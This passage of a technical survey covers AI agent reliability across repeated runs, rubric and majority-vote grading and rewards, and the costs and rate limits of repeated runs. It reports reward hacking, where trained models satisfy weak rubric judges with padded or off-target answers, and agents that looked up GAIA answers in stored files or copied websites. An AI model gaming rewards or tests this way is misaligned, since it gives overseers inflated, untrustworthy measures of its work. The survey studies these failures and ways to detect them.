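Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of agents across runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the service allowed it.

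One run per question would have been a poor basis for comparing the four models. When Mehta simulated single-run evaluations, 29.3% of them produced a different ranking from the full data.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in three ways. Outcome consistency depends on the share $p$ of runs that succeed at a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when half of the runs succeed. The score is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

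$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

It rewards an agent for repeating its result, whether that is success or failure, so it differs from pass^k:

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that three runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An earlier version of the formula scored every task zero if its runs did not all have the same result. The team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website. Outcome consistency scores from the preprint are therefore out of date.

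The other two measures concern how the agent worked. Trajectory consistency compares how often two runs use each type of action, and separately uses the same kind of edit count as Yagubyan to compare the order of the actions. This measure covers only successful runs because, as Princeton's *Methodology* explains, runs can fail in unrelated ways. Resource consistency compares costs, times and numbers of calls across runs. It falls as the standard deviation grows relative to the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

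Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same types of actions but in a different order. On the tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for types of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Some difference between the two sets of scores is inevitable, because runs with the same order must also have the same mix of actions, but runs with the same mix can differ in order. Varying the order is harmless when an agent looks up a booking and a policy, but not when it sometimes pays a refund before checking either.

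The main finding is that reliability has improved less than accuracy. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness (how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results). On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. On τ-bench, the newest models made small gains in reliability. The ranges across all 15 agents are weaker evidence. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two are measured on different scales.

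Consistency scores also need to be read alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that succeeds about half the time scores 0.55. The weaker agent scores higher because it fails at most tasks every time. Even an agent with the same 16.7% chance of success on every task would score 0.44, whereas one with a 50% chance on every task would score zero.

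Consistency also varies by type of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. That variety can help when, for example, someone wants an agent to suggest new ideas.

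The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker does not show whether later models are steadier. While adding these models, the team found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that had copied the test, and blocked access to both. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because an agent that looks up the answer every time gives consistent, correct answers.

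## Grading several times with fresh criteria

Self-generated criteria and repeated runs are easy to combine, because a model that can write one rubric can write ten. Someone assessing a tenant's email to a landlord could repeat any of three steps:

- producing the answer, which gives ten emails to choose from
- writing the rubric, which gives ten lists of criteria for the same email
- applying the rubric, which gives ten sets of verdicts from the same list

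Producing more emails gives more options to choose from, but it does not make any one email's grade more accurate. Picking the highest-scoring of ten also favors emails that the judge happened to overrate. Repeating either of the other two steps makes a grade steadier, though repeating each one reduces a different kind of error.

### A simple model of grading error

Suppose a judge's score can be wrong for three reasons. The first is a shared bias $b$, which is the same in every rubric and every grading, such as a false belief about a drug's maximum dose. The second is rubric error, which varies from list to list because one list may omit the phone number and another may include it. The third is grading error, which varies each time the judge applies the same list. Let $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ be the variances of the rubric and grading errors. If these errors are independent and average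 zero, then averaging over $m$ rubrics, each applied $k$ times, gives an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{mk}$$

As an illustration, with invented numbers, let $b^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_G^2$ all equal 4:

| Rubrics | Gradings with each | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 + 4 + 0.5 = 8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 |
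| 8 | 1 | 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 |

Eight gradings reduce the grading error by the same amount however they are divided among rubrics, but using a fresh rubric for each grading also averages out the rubric error. Repetition cannot bring the total error below 4, the part due to shared bias.

Fresh rubrics are less attractive if writing them takes a lot of compute. If writing a rubric takes $c$ times as much compute as applying it, the best number of gradings per rubric is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_G^2/\sigma_R^2}$. With equal variances and $c = 4$, the best number is two.

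An evaluator can estimate the two variances without ground truth by grading one answer several times with each of several rubrics, then comparing the spread of scores within rubrics to the spread between them. The shared bias can't be detected from those scores, so measuring it requires answers of known quality. In RubricBench, accuracy stayed flat as more rubrics were sampled, as the model predicts when shared bias accounts for most of the error.

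### New criteria for every judgment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes new criteria for every grading. It reads a request and the candidate answers, writes weighted criteria, discusses the answers and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Software repeats the process with the answers in shuffled order and adds up each answer's scores.

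In one example, the judge compared two programs for computing a number sequence. The better program won one sample 9 to 5 and another 10 to 7. The total over three samples was 27 to 20, so the third must have been an 8–8 tie, which the other two broke.

Liu and colleagues trained the judge to write criteria using labelled comparisons, rewarding it when it gave its highest score to the answer already known to be better. GPT-4o had no such training, and writing criteria barely changed its accuracy, which fell from 76.1% to 75.9% on a set of difficult chat comparisons and from 56.0% to 55.6% on precise instructions.

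The table shows the trained judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks, which mostly test whether it can pick the better answer. The filter in the last two rows is a second model, trained on labelled examples to predict whether a judgment is correct. Only the highest-rated half of the judgments counts toward the total.

| Judgments combined | With its own criteria | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| One, greedy decoding | 69.9% | 67.5% |
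| One, sampled | 67.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | |
| 8, filtered | 72.0% | |
| 32, filtered | 72.8% | |

Liu and colleagues report that 32 samples score 3.1 points higher than a single sample. One greedy judgment already scores 2 points higher than a single sample, so the gain over the best single judgment is only 1.1 points. Fresh criteria and repetition each helped, but the criteria did not make repetition much more effective. Going from one greedy judgment to eight samples added 0.7 points with criteria and 0.5 without.

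The filter helped more than extra samples did, since eight filtered judgments beat 32 unfiltered ones. The filter also brings in outside evidence through the labels it was trained on.

On questions with verifiable answers, such as math and science problems, shared bias accounted for most of the error. One greedy judgment was right 59.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Combining 32 judgments raised accuracy to 60.4%, and keeping only the eight the filter rated highest raised it to 64.7%. With the correct answer in the prompt, the judge was right 91.6% of the time.

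Liu and colleagues read ten of the judge's mistakes on each benchmark. In most cases the criteria were correct, but the judge could not apply them because doing so required counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge.

### Checking the checks

When a judge finds a specific mistake, people or another model can verify it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to grade mathematical proofs without reference solutions. It applies the same rubric to every problem, giving a proof 1 point if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

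Mathematicians graded a set of proofs, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those grades. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. It could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but listing problems that don't exist, so the researchers trained a second checker, also on expert grades, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They call this second check meta-verification.

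With both checkers, software can label a new proof in four steps:

1. Run the verifier several times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, run several meta-checks, and treat the analysis as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, label the proof with that score.
4. If no analysis reports a legitimate problem, label the proof 1. Discard the remaining cases or send them to experts.

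Suppose six of eight analyses find no errors in a proof, while two report the same fatal gap and the meta-checks confirm both. A majority vote would accept the proof, but this rule rejects it if two valid analyses are enough for rejection. This is sensible because one real gap makes a proof invalid, even if most analyses miss it.

For the hardest problems, the system also searched for better proofs, starting with 64 per problem and checking each one 64 times. It then repeatedly revised the best ones, using analyses that had found flaws, and stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check has an independent 20% chance of catching a particular error, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million. If each check has only a 5% chance, that rises to almost 4%, and if the verifier never detects that kind of error, all 64 checks will miss it.

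As an outside check, mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When the system did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

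These results support the acceptance rule, but they cover only two dozen competition problems and don't establish how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figure. The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training, though the verifier had learned from experts by then.

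### When agreement becomes a reward

Developers can also use these signals to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question and receives a number, called a reward, for each. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the majority vote as the reward. The model answers each question 64 times, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. They trained the models on a test's questions without the answer key, then measured the accuracy of single runs on the same test.

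| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 29.1% |
| After | 40.2% | 68.1% | 83.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 26.9% | 57.8% | 82.3% | 48.1% |
| After | 46.7% | 69.1% | 89.3% | 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the 7B model scored nearly as high as it did when the researchers trained it on the same questions with the correct answers. After training, a smaller model's single runs on AMC scored more than 20 points above its majority vote before training. The limit on voting applies to a fixed model, but training changes the model and therefore its later votes.

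Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. It averaged 2,339 tokens on the easiest problems, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, it averaged 624 tokens on these problems and got 71.2% right. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing to finish or to state its answer clearly, and training can fix that without teaching it any mathematics. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

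Training can work even when many majority answers are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten runs give 30 three times, 12 once and six other wrong answers once each. The majority answer, 30, is wrong, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0.

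The 92% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, though. In this example, six of the ten rewards are correct, but the only answer rewarded is 30, which is wrong, so training makes that answer more common. The benefit has to come from questions where the majority answer is right.

If there are too few such questions, training reinforces the model's errors. Rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more frequent, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a complete collapse. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong, and agreement rose toward 1 while accuracy fell to zero. In a separate test, increasing the number of runs from 16 to 64 made training steadier, but more runs can't correct a wrong answer that the model favors.

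After such training, agreement is also a poor way to assess the model, because training raises agreement whether or not the answers are right. As a remedy, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also learning from answers marked as wrong. That protects against weak majorities but not against consistent errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to answers that an external tool supports, which can overturn even a large majority. Training a separate verifier on majority answers is riskier because, as *TRUER* (2026) points out, the verifier may learn the same errors.

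### When a checklist becomes a reward

Majority votes can't provide rewards for open-ended answers, but rubric scores can. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others, using physicians' criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Only the basis for the reward changed:

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
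|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Generated rubrics added 8 points without a reference answer, and about 4 more with one. The size of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is no larger than the model being trained, led to 31.9%.

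This improvement on physicians' criteria seems to conflict with Skalnes and colleagues' finding that editing answers to pass generated rubrics rarely raises expert scores. But they edited answers from a strong model that already met the obvious requirements, while Qwen2.5-7B still had to learn many of them.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers the clearest comparison between repeated grading with and without criteria. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests after seeing sample answers of varying quality. It then scored two answers to each request 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and software averaged the scores. If a program could check a requirement exactly, its result counted too. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to prefer the answer with the higher total. For comparison, the larger model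 also scored each answer 25 times without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | 25 scores, no checklist | 25 scores per checklist item |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all requirements met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

With a checklist, training on the averaged scores improved the small model on all five benchmarks, but without one it made the model worse on all five. The programs explain only part of the difference, because the model still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

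Repeating the scoring mattered much less than having criteria. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about the same with 3 to 25 scores per item, though gains on FollowBench were less consistent with fewer than 25. Using five scores instead of 25 cut the grading time from 92 hours to 40.

In both experiments a different model gave the grades, so neither shows a model improving entirely on its own. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which trains a model to write a rubric before it answers, warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria can write a few trivial ones. The method therefore adds a second reward for meeting a separate reference rubric.

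### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model in training can also learn to earn rewards without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. In early versions of the checklist experiment, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without off-topic material.

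In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress is of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models from different families graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

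| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel thought the answers had failed most of the newly credited criteria. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical questions. Scores on HealthBench also peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger judge they rose until the end of training.

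The judges' mistakes were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. Applied to the tenant's email, they would look like this:

- The criterion asks for a repair by a definite date, and the judge accepts a request for a repair with no date.
- The criterion asks for a phone number, and the judge accepts "please call me" as if the number were there.
- The criterion asks for the day the heating failed, and the judge accepts a general complaint about the heating.

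The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share for both. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent some mistakes of the first kind. Repeated grading would help only if the judge sometimes noticed the missing part.

These results also cast some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because GPT-4o-mini both provided their training rewards and graded their main HealthBench results. But at least part of the improvement was real, since their method improved accuracy on GPQA, which has an answer key, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's overall scores.

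A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred its answers, while models grading without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An answer can meet many of the criteria just by mentioning something, and a longer answer can mention more.

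Developers can watch for hacking without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Developers could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, although the evidence comes from only four training runs of one model.

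Another approach is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every step, which makes it harder for a model to earn rewards with a fixed template. This needs no extra calls to the judge. However, every version of the rubric comes from the same list, so a requirement missing from that list stays missing throughout training.

Developers can add questions with known answers to the training when they have them. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model received rewards for correct answers on closed questions and for rubric scores on open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

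## Latency, rate limits and the price of running agents repeatedly

Running an agent ten times uses about ten times as much money and account quota as running it once, and can keep a user waiting several times as long. Writing and applying criteria adds more calls to the model.

### How long several runs take

Latency is the time from a request to its finished result. When runs go in parallel, the result has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose run times follow an exponential distribution, in which most runs are fairly short and a few are very long. With five runs in progress, the next one to finish takes on average a fifth of the mean run time. With four left it takes a quarter, and so on. The slowest of the five therefore finishes after

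$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1 = 2.28$$

times the mean, and the slowest of ten after 2.93 times. The penalty is smaller if every run needs some minimum time. If half of the mean is a fixed minimum and only the rest varies exponentially, the factor for five runs falls to 1.64.

Average completion times understate the risk of missing a deadline. If a run takes four minutes on average, the slowest of five averages about nine, but all five finish within ten minutes only 65% of the time.

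Five runs in sequence take five times the mean, but they can stop once the outcome is certain. In a vote of five, three matching answers settle the result. If 90% of runs give one answer and 10% give another, it takes 3.3 runs on average to get three that match. Parallel runs can also stop early if the software cancels the unfinished ones:

| Method | Computing used, in runs | Average wait, in mean run times |
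|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 1 |
| Five in sequence | 5 | 5 |
| In sequence, stopping when three match | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Five in parallel, waiting for all | 5 | 2.3 |
| Five in parallel, cancelling the rest when three match | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The last row is too good to expect in practice. If all runs took the same time, they would finish together and cancelling would save nothing. Cancelling also gives quick runs more influence than slow ones, which lowers accuracy if correct answers take longer. The figure of 3.3 includes the partial work of cancelled runs, because providers can charge for it. Bahuguna found that the provider's bill was slightly higher than the experiment's records, which had missed requests that the software sent and then abandoned.

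### Requests, tokens and money

A rate limit is a provider's cap on the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI caps requests and tokens per minute or per day, and Google caps requests per minute, requests per day and input tokens per minute. Once an account reaches any one of its caps, further requests return errors.

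Agents usually reach the token rate limit before the request rate limit, because they send the record of their work back to the model at every step. A task with fifty steps and an average record of 30,000 tokens uses 1.5 million input tokens. Running 200 such tasks ten times each uses 3 billion. At a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, this takes at least 25 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for running each task once.

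The time depends heavily on the model and the account. These are Anthropic's standard input limits in early December 2026, for its lowest and highest standard tiers:

| Model and tier | Input tokens per minute | 200 single runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start | 500,000 | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Start | 2 million | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Scale | 4 million | 1.25 hours | 12.5 hours |
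| Claude Opus 5.5, Scale | 10 million | 0.5 hours | 5 hours |

Prompt caching can shorten these times. The provider saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later request begins with the same text, as most of an agent's requests do. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache toward its standard input limits. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million, and the 2,000 runs need 5 hours instead of 25. The output limit could then become the bottleneck, since 400,000 tokens a minute over those five hours allows 60,000 per run.

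Cached tokens do count toward the limits at OpenAI and, according to Google's *Context caching*, at Google. With the same limit of 2 million, the job would still take 25 hours at either company, although it would cost less. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the beginning of a prompt for at least 30 minutes, and on most recent models a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. At those rates, sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times as much as sending it once at the normal price. Caching doesn't make runs less independent, because the model still generates a new response each time.

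An account can reach its spending limit before its token limit. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so 3 billion uncached tokens cost $12,000. At 2 million uncached input tokens a minute, an account in Anthropic's Start tier would reach its $500 monthly spending limit in about an hour. Google also limits spending over any ten minutes, to $10 for some accounts in its first paid tier. If a run costs $2, such an account can start about five every ten minutes, even if its other limits allow more.

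### Bursts and retries

Starting many runs at once can trigger errors even when an account is within its per-minute limits. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, and it also limits how far an account's use of a model can rise above its recent peak. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute takes six increases, or an hour and a half.

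Software normally responds to a rate-limit error with exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failed attempt, for instance 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds. OpenAI recommends adding a small random delay. Ten runs that start together tend to reach the limit together, and without the random delay they would also retry together. If the error message gives a waiting time, the software should wait at least that long.

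Retrying too eagerly makes rate limiting worse, since failed requests count toward OpenAI's per-minute limit. If an agent tries a call up to five times, and the library it uses makes up to three attempts each time, one call can become 15 requests. Some errors shouldn't trigger a retry. For example, an account that has reached Anthropic's monthly spending cap will keep getting errors until the next month unless it moves to a higher tier.

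A high cap on answer length can also use up quota. OpenAI counts a request as the larger of the cap and an estimate based on the request's length, so a cap of 50,000 tokens can count in full even if the answer is only 2,000 tokens long. OpenAI therefore recommends setting the cap close to the expected length, but a reasoning model may then reach the cap before it gives an answer. Anthropic avoids this problem by counting only the tokens the model writes.

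### Half price for a delay

Batch services process requests when capacity is available, at half the normal price. Anthropic's *Batch processing* reports that most batches finish within an hour. Requests expire if they are still waiting after 24 hours. OpenAI's *Batch API* also has a 24-hour limit, and Google's *Batch API* has a 24-hour target but usually finishes sooner. All three companies give batches separate rate limits, so a large evaluation doesn't use up the quota that serves live customers.

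The separate limits can still be tight. In July 2026, Google allowed accounts in its first paid tier to queue 5 million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, enough for three of the runs in the example. The next tier allowed 500 million.

Batch and caching discounts may not combine. Anthropic applies both, but it can't guarantee that a batched request's text will be in the cache. Its customers typically see 30% to 98% of cached input reused. On Google Cloud, the 90% discount on cached tokens replaces the batch discount, according to Google's *Batch inference with Gemini*.

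Batches suit grading and repeated answers to single questions. They suit agents less well, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. If an agent uses tools that its owner runs, every step needs a new batch. All 2,000 runs can share one batch per step, but 50 steps at an hour each take more than two days. Anthropic's batches can run Anthropic's tools, such as web search and code execution, without returning to the customer at every step, so an agent that needs only those tools avoids most of the delay.

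### What an agent can't simply repeat

Creating a fresh environment for every run takes time, and providers also limit the rate. Anthropic's agent-hosting service accepts at most 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and environments, so if every run needs a new session and a new environment, 2,000 runs take at least 13 minutes to set up.

Some actions have effects that starting again from a fresh copy of the environment can't undo. If an agent emails a customer, running it ten times sends ten emails. One solution is a test environment that records emails and payments without sending them, though nobody will reply to the emails. Another is to have several runs each propose an action, compare the proposals, and carry out only one.

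Retries carry the same danger. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets software recognize a request it has already handled. But Bahuguna's software, which used one to skip calls it had already made, missed five, and the provider charged for them twice. That cost almost nothing, but five duplicate refunds would be more serious.

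### When missing runs look like disagreement

A failed run can be mistaken for one that disagrees with the others. Suppose six of ten runs approve a refund, two refuse it and two time out. Agreement is 0.6 if the timeouts count as different answers and 0.75 if they are excluded. A rate limit on a search tool can be harder to notice, because the agent may get an error, answer from memory instead, and give a different answer for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

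Leaving out failed runs can let a wrong answer win a majority vote. Suppose six of ten runs would reach the right answer and four the same wrong one, but the right answer takes longer to find. If a time limit cuts off four of the six correct runs, the wrong answer wins four votes to two.

Bahuguna ran into this problem while trying to repeat an experiment on a second model with its separate reasoning switched off. A trial of 32 runs suggested that 6,144 tokens would be enough for every answer. In the full experiment, 29% of runs reached that limit, and answers were on average 65% longer than projected. The trial had used the first eight problems in the test, and answers to the other problems the model reached were 1.7 times as long. Bahuguna didn't score the results because the runs that finished were disproportionately the short ones.

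An attempt to test three reasoning models on a service that charged by the token also failed. One was unavailable, and the long reasoning of the other two used up the output limit:

| Model | Output limit | Runs that gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | | Not available on the service |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16,384 tokens | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,048 or 4,096 tokens | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8,192 tokens | 59% |

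For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason separately, answered 99.5% of the time with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B come from only four to eight problems, and Bahuguna's budget was only $4.70 for all 14,125 requests. The experiment therefore shows that token charges make long-winded models expensive to run repeatedly, but not that testing them is impossible. All three models are free to download, so for someone with suitable hardware, extra tokens would mostly add running time.

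Anyone who compares runs should record why each one ended and report the share that finished. Runs that fail because of a provider's limit should start again from a clean environment. Runs that reach the agent's own limit need more time or tokens. Otherwise, the agreement figure will cover only the quick runs.

### Cheaper grading

Grading adds relatively little to the bill when the outputs are short compared with the runs that produced them. Suppose each of the 2,000 runs produces a report of 20,000 tokens, and a model writes eight criteria for each of the 200 tasks. Writing the criteria takes 200 calls. Checking one criterion at a time takes 16,000 calls and 320 million input tokens, which is 2 hours 40 minutes at 2 million tokens a minute. Checking all eight in one call takes 2,000 calls and 20 minutes. If the judge reads 100,000 tokens of each agent's log instead of the report, checking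 one criterion at a time takes more than 13 hours.

Checking everything in one call may make the grades worse, as it did for the 2023 judge model that Saha and colleagues tested. An alternative is to keep the calls separate and cache the report. The software puts the report at the start of each prompt and the criterion at the end, so only the first call has to process the whole report. At OpenAI's usual rates, the report then costs 1.95 times its normal input price across the eight calls, instead of 8 times. Cached tokens still count toward OpenAI's quota, however.

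Grading is a bigger problem in training, because a model can't learn from an answer until the grade arrives. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, note that slow grading, rate limits and failed calls all stall training. Their standard setup graded 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes through the data. That is 80 calls per prompt, for a total of about 1 million calls on their medical prompts and 1.6 million on their science prompts. If call times are exponentially distributed, the slowest of 16 parallel calls takes, on average, 3.4 times the mean call time.

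Their alternative uses no judge or other grading, and it needs only one answer per prompt in each pass. One copy of the model sees the question and the rubric, while the copy being trained sees only the question and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the second copy's probabilities toward those of the copy with the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues' method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on medical tests and 4.9 on science tests across four small models. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5, which the researchers treat as a tie. A stronger judge did better than their method in some settings. The method helps with training but can't grade a finished answer, and a model trained this way would presumably also learn any mistakes in the rubric.

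A smaller judge is another way to save. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of getting verdicts from Qwen3 models. The model wrote its verdict, software compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", or a simple classifier read the verdict from the model's internal activity. Scores on science questions run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to criteria that answers met and criteria they failed:

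| Judge | Written verdict | Yes/No probabilities | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The savings from simply switching to a smaller judge don't justify the loss in quality, but reading the judge's internal activity recovers most of that loss. When the 1.7B classifier supplied the rewards for training another model, that model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Written verdicts from the 8B model raised it only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

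The classifier needs labelled training examples, which came from GPT-4o, and it works only on models whose internal activity the user can read. Its scores measure how well it imitates GPT-4o. In a check of 600 verdicts from a separate, more general dataset, people agreed with GPT-4o on 91%, with important criteria weighted more heavily.

### Stopping early and repeating selectively

A fixed number of runs spends as much on easy tasks as on hard ones. A simple alternative is to stop when one answer leads by $d$ votes. If there are two possible answers, with probabilities $p$ and $q = 1-p$, and $P$ is the chance that the more probable one wins, the average number of runs is

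$$\frac{d\,(2P-1)}{p-q}, \qquad P=\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}$$

Suppose each run has an 80% chance of being right. Stopping once one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer 98.5% of the time and takes 4.8 runs on average. A fixed vote of nine is right 98.0% of the time, so early stopping saves almost half of the runs without losing accuracy. But its runs must happen one after another, so it takes 4.8 times as long as a single run, while nine parallel runs take 2.8 times as long. If each run is right only 20% of the time, the rule stops just as quickly, but 98.5% of its answers are wrong.

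Early stopping has also saved runs on hard questions, as in Ding's simulation. Bahuguna's agreement filter, which goes on from eight runs to 64 only when too few of the eight agree, is by Bahuguna's account essentially the same as Adaptive-Consistency, an early-stopping method that Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on easier questions. On GPQA, the filter saved runs at almost no cost in accuracy:

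| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: average runs | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: average runs | Llama-3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 64 | 64 | 36.9% | 64 | 31.3% |
| Filter | 40.4 | 36.8% | 45.6 | 31.2% |
| Always 32 | 32 | 36.2% | 32 | 30.3% |

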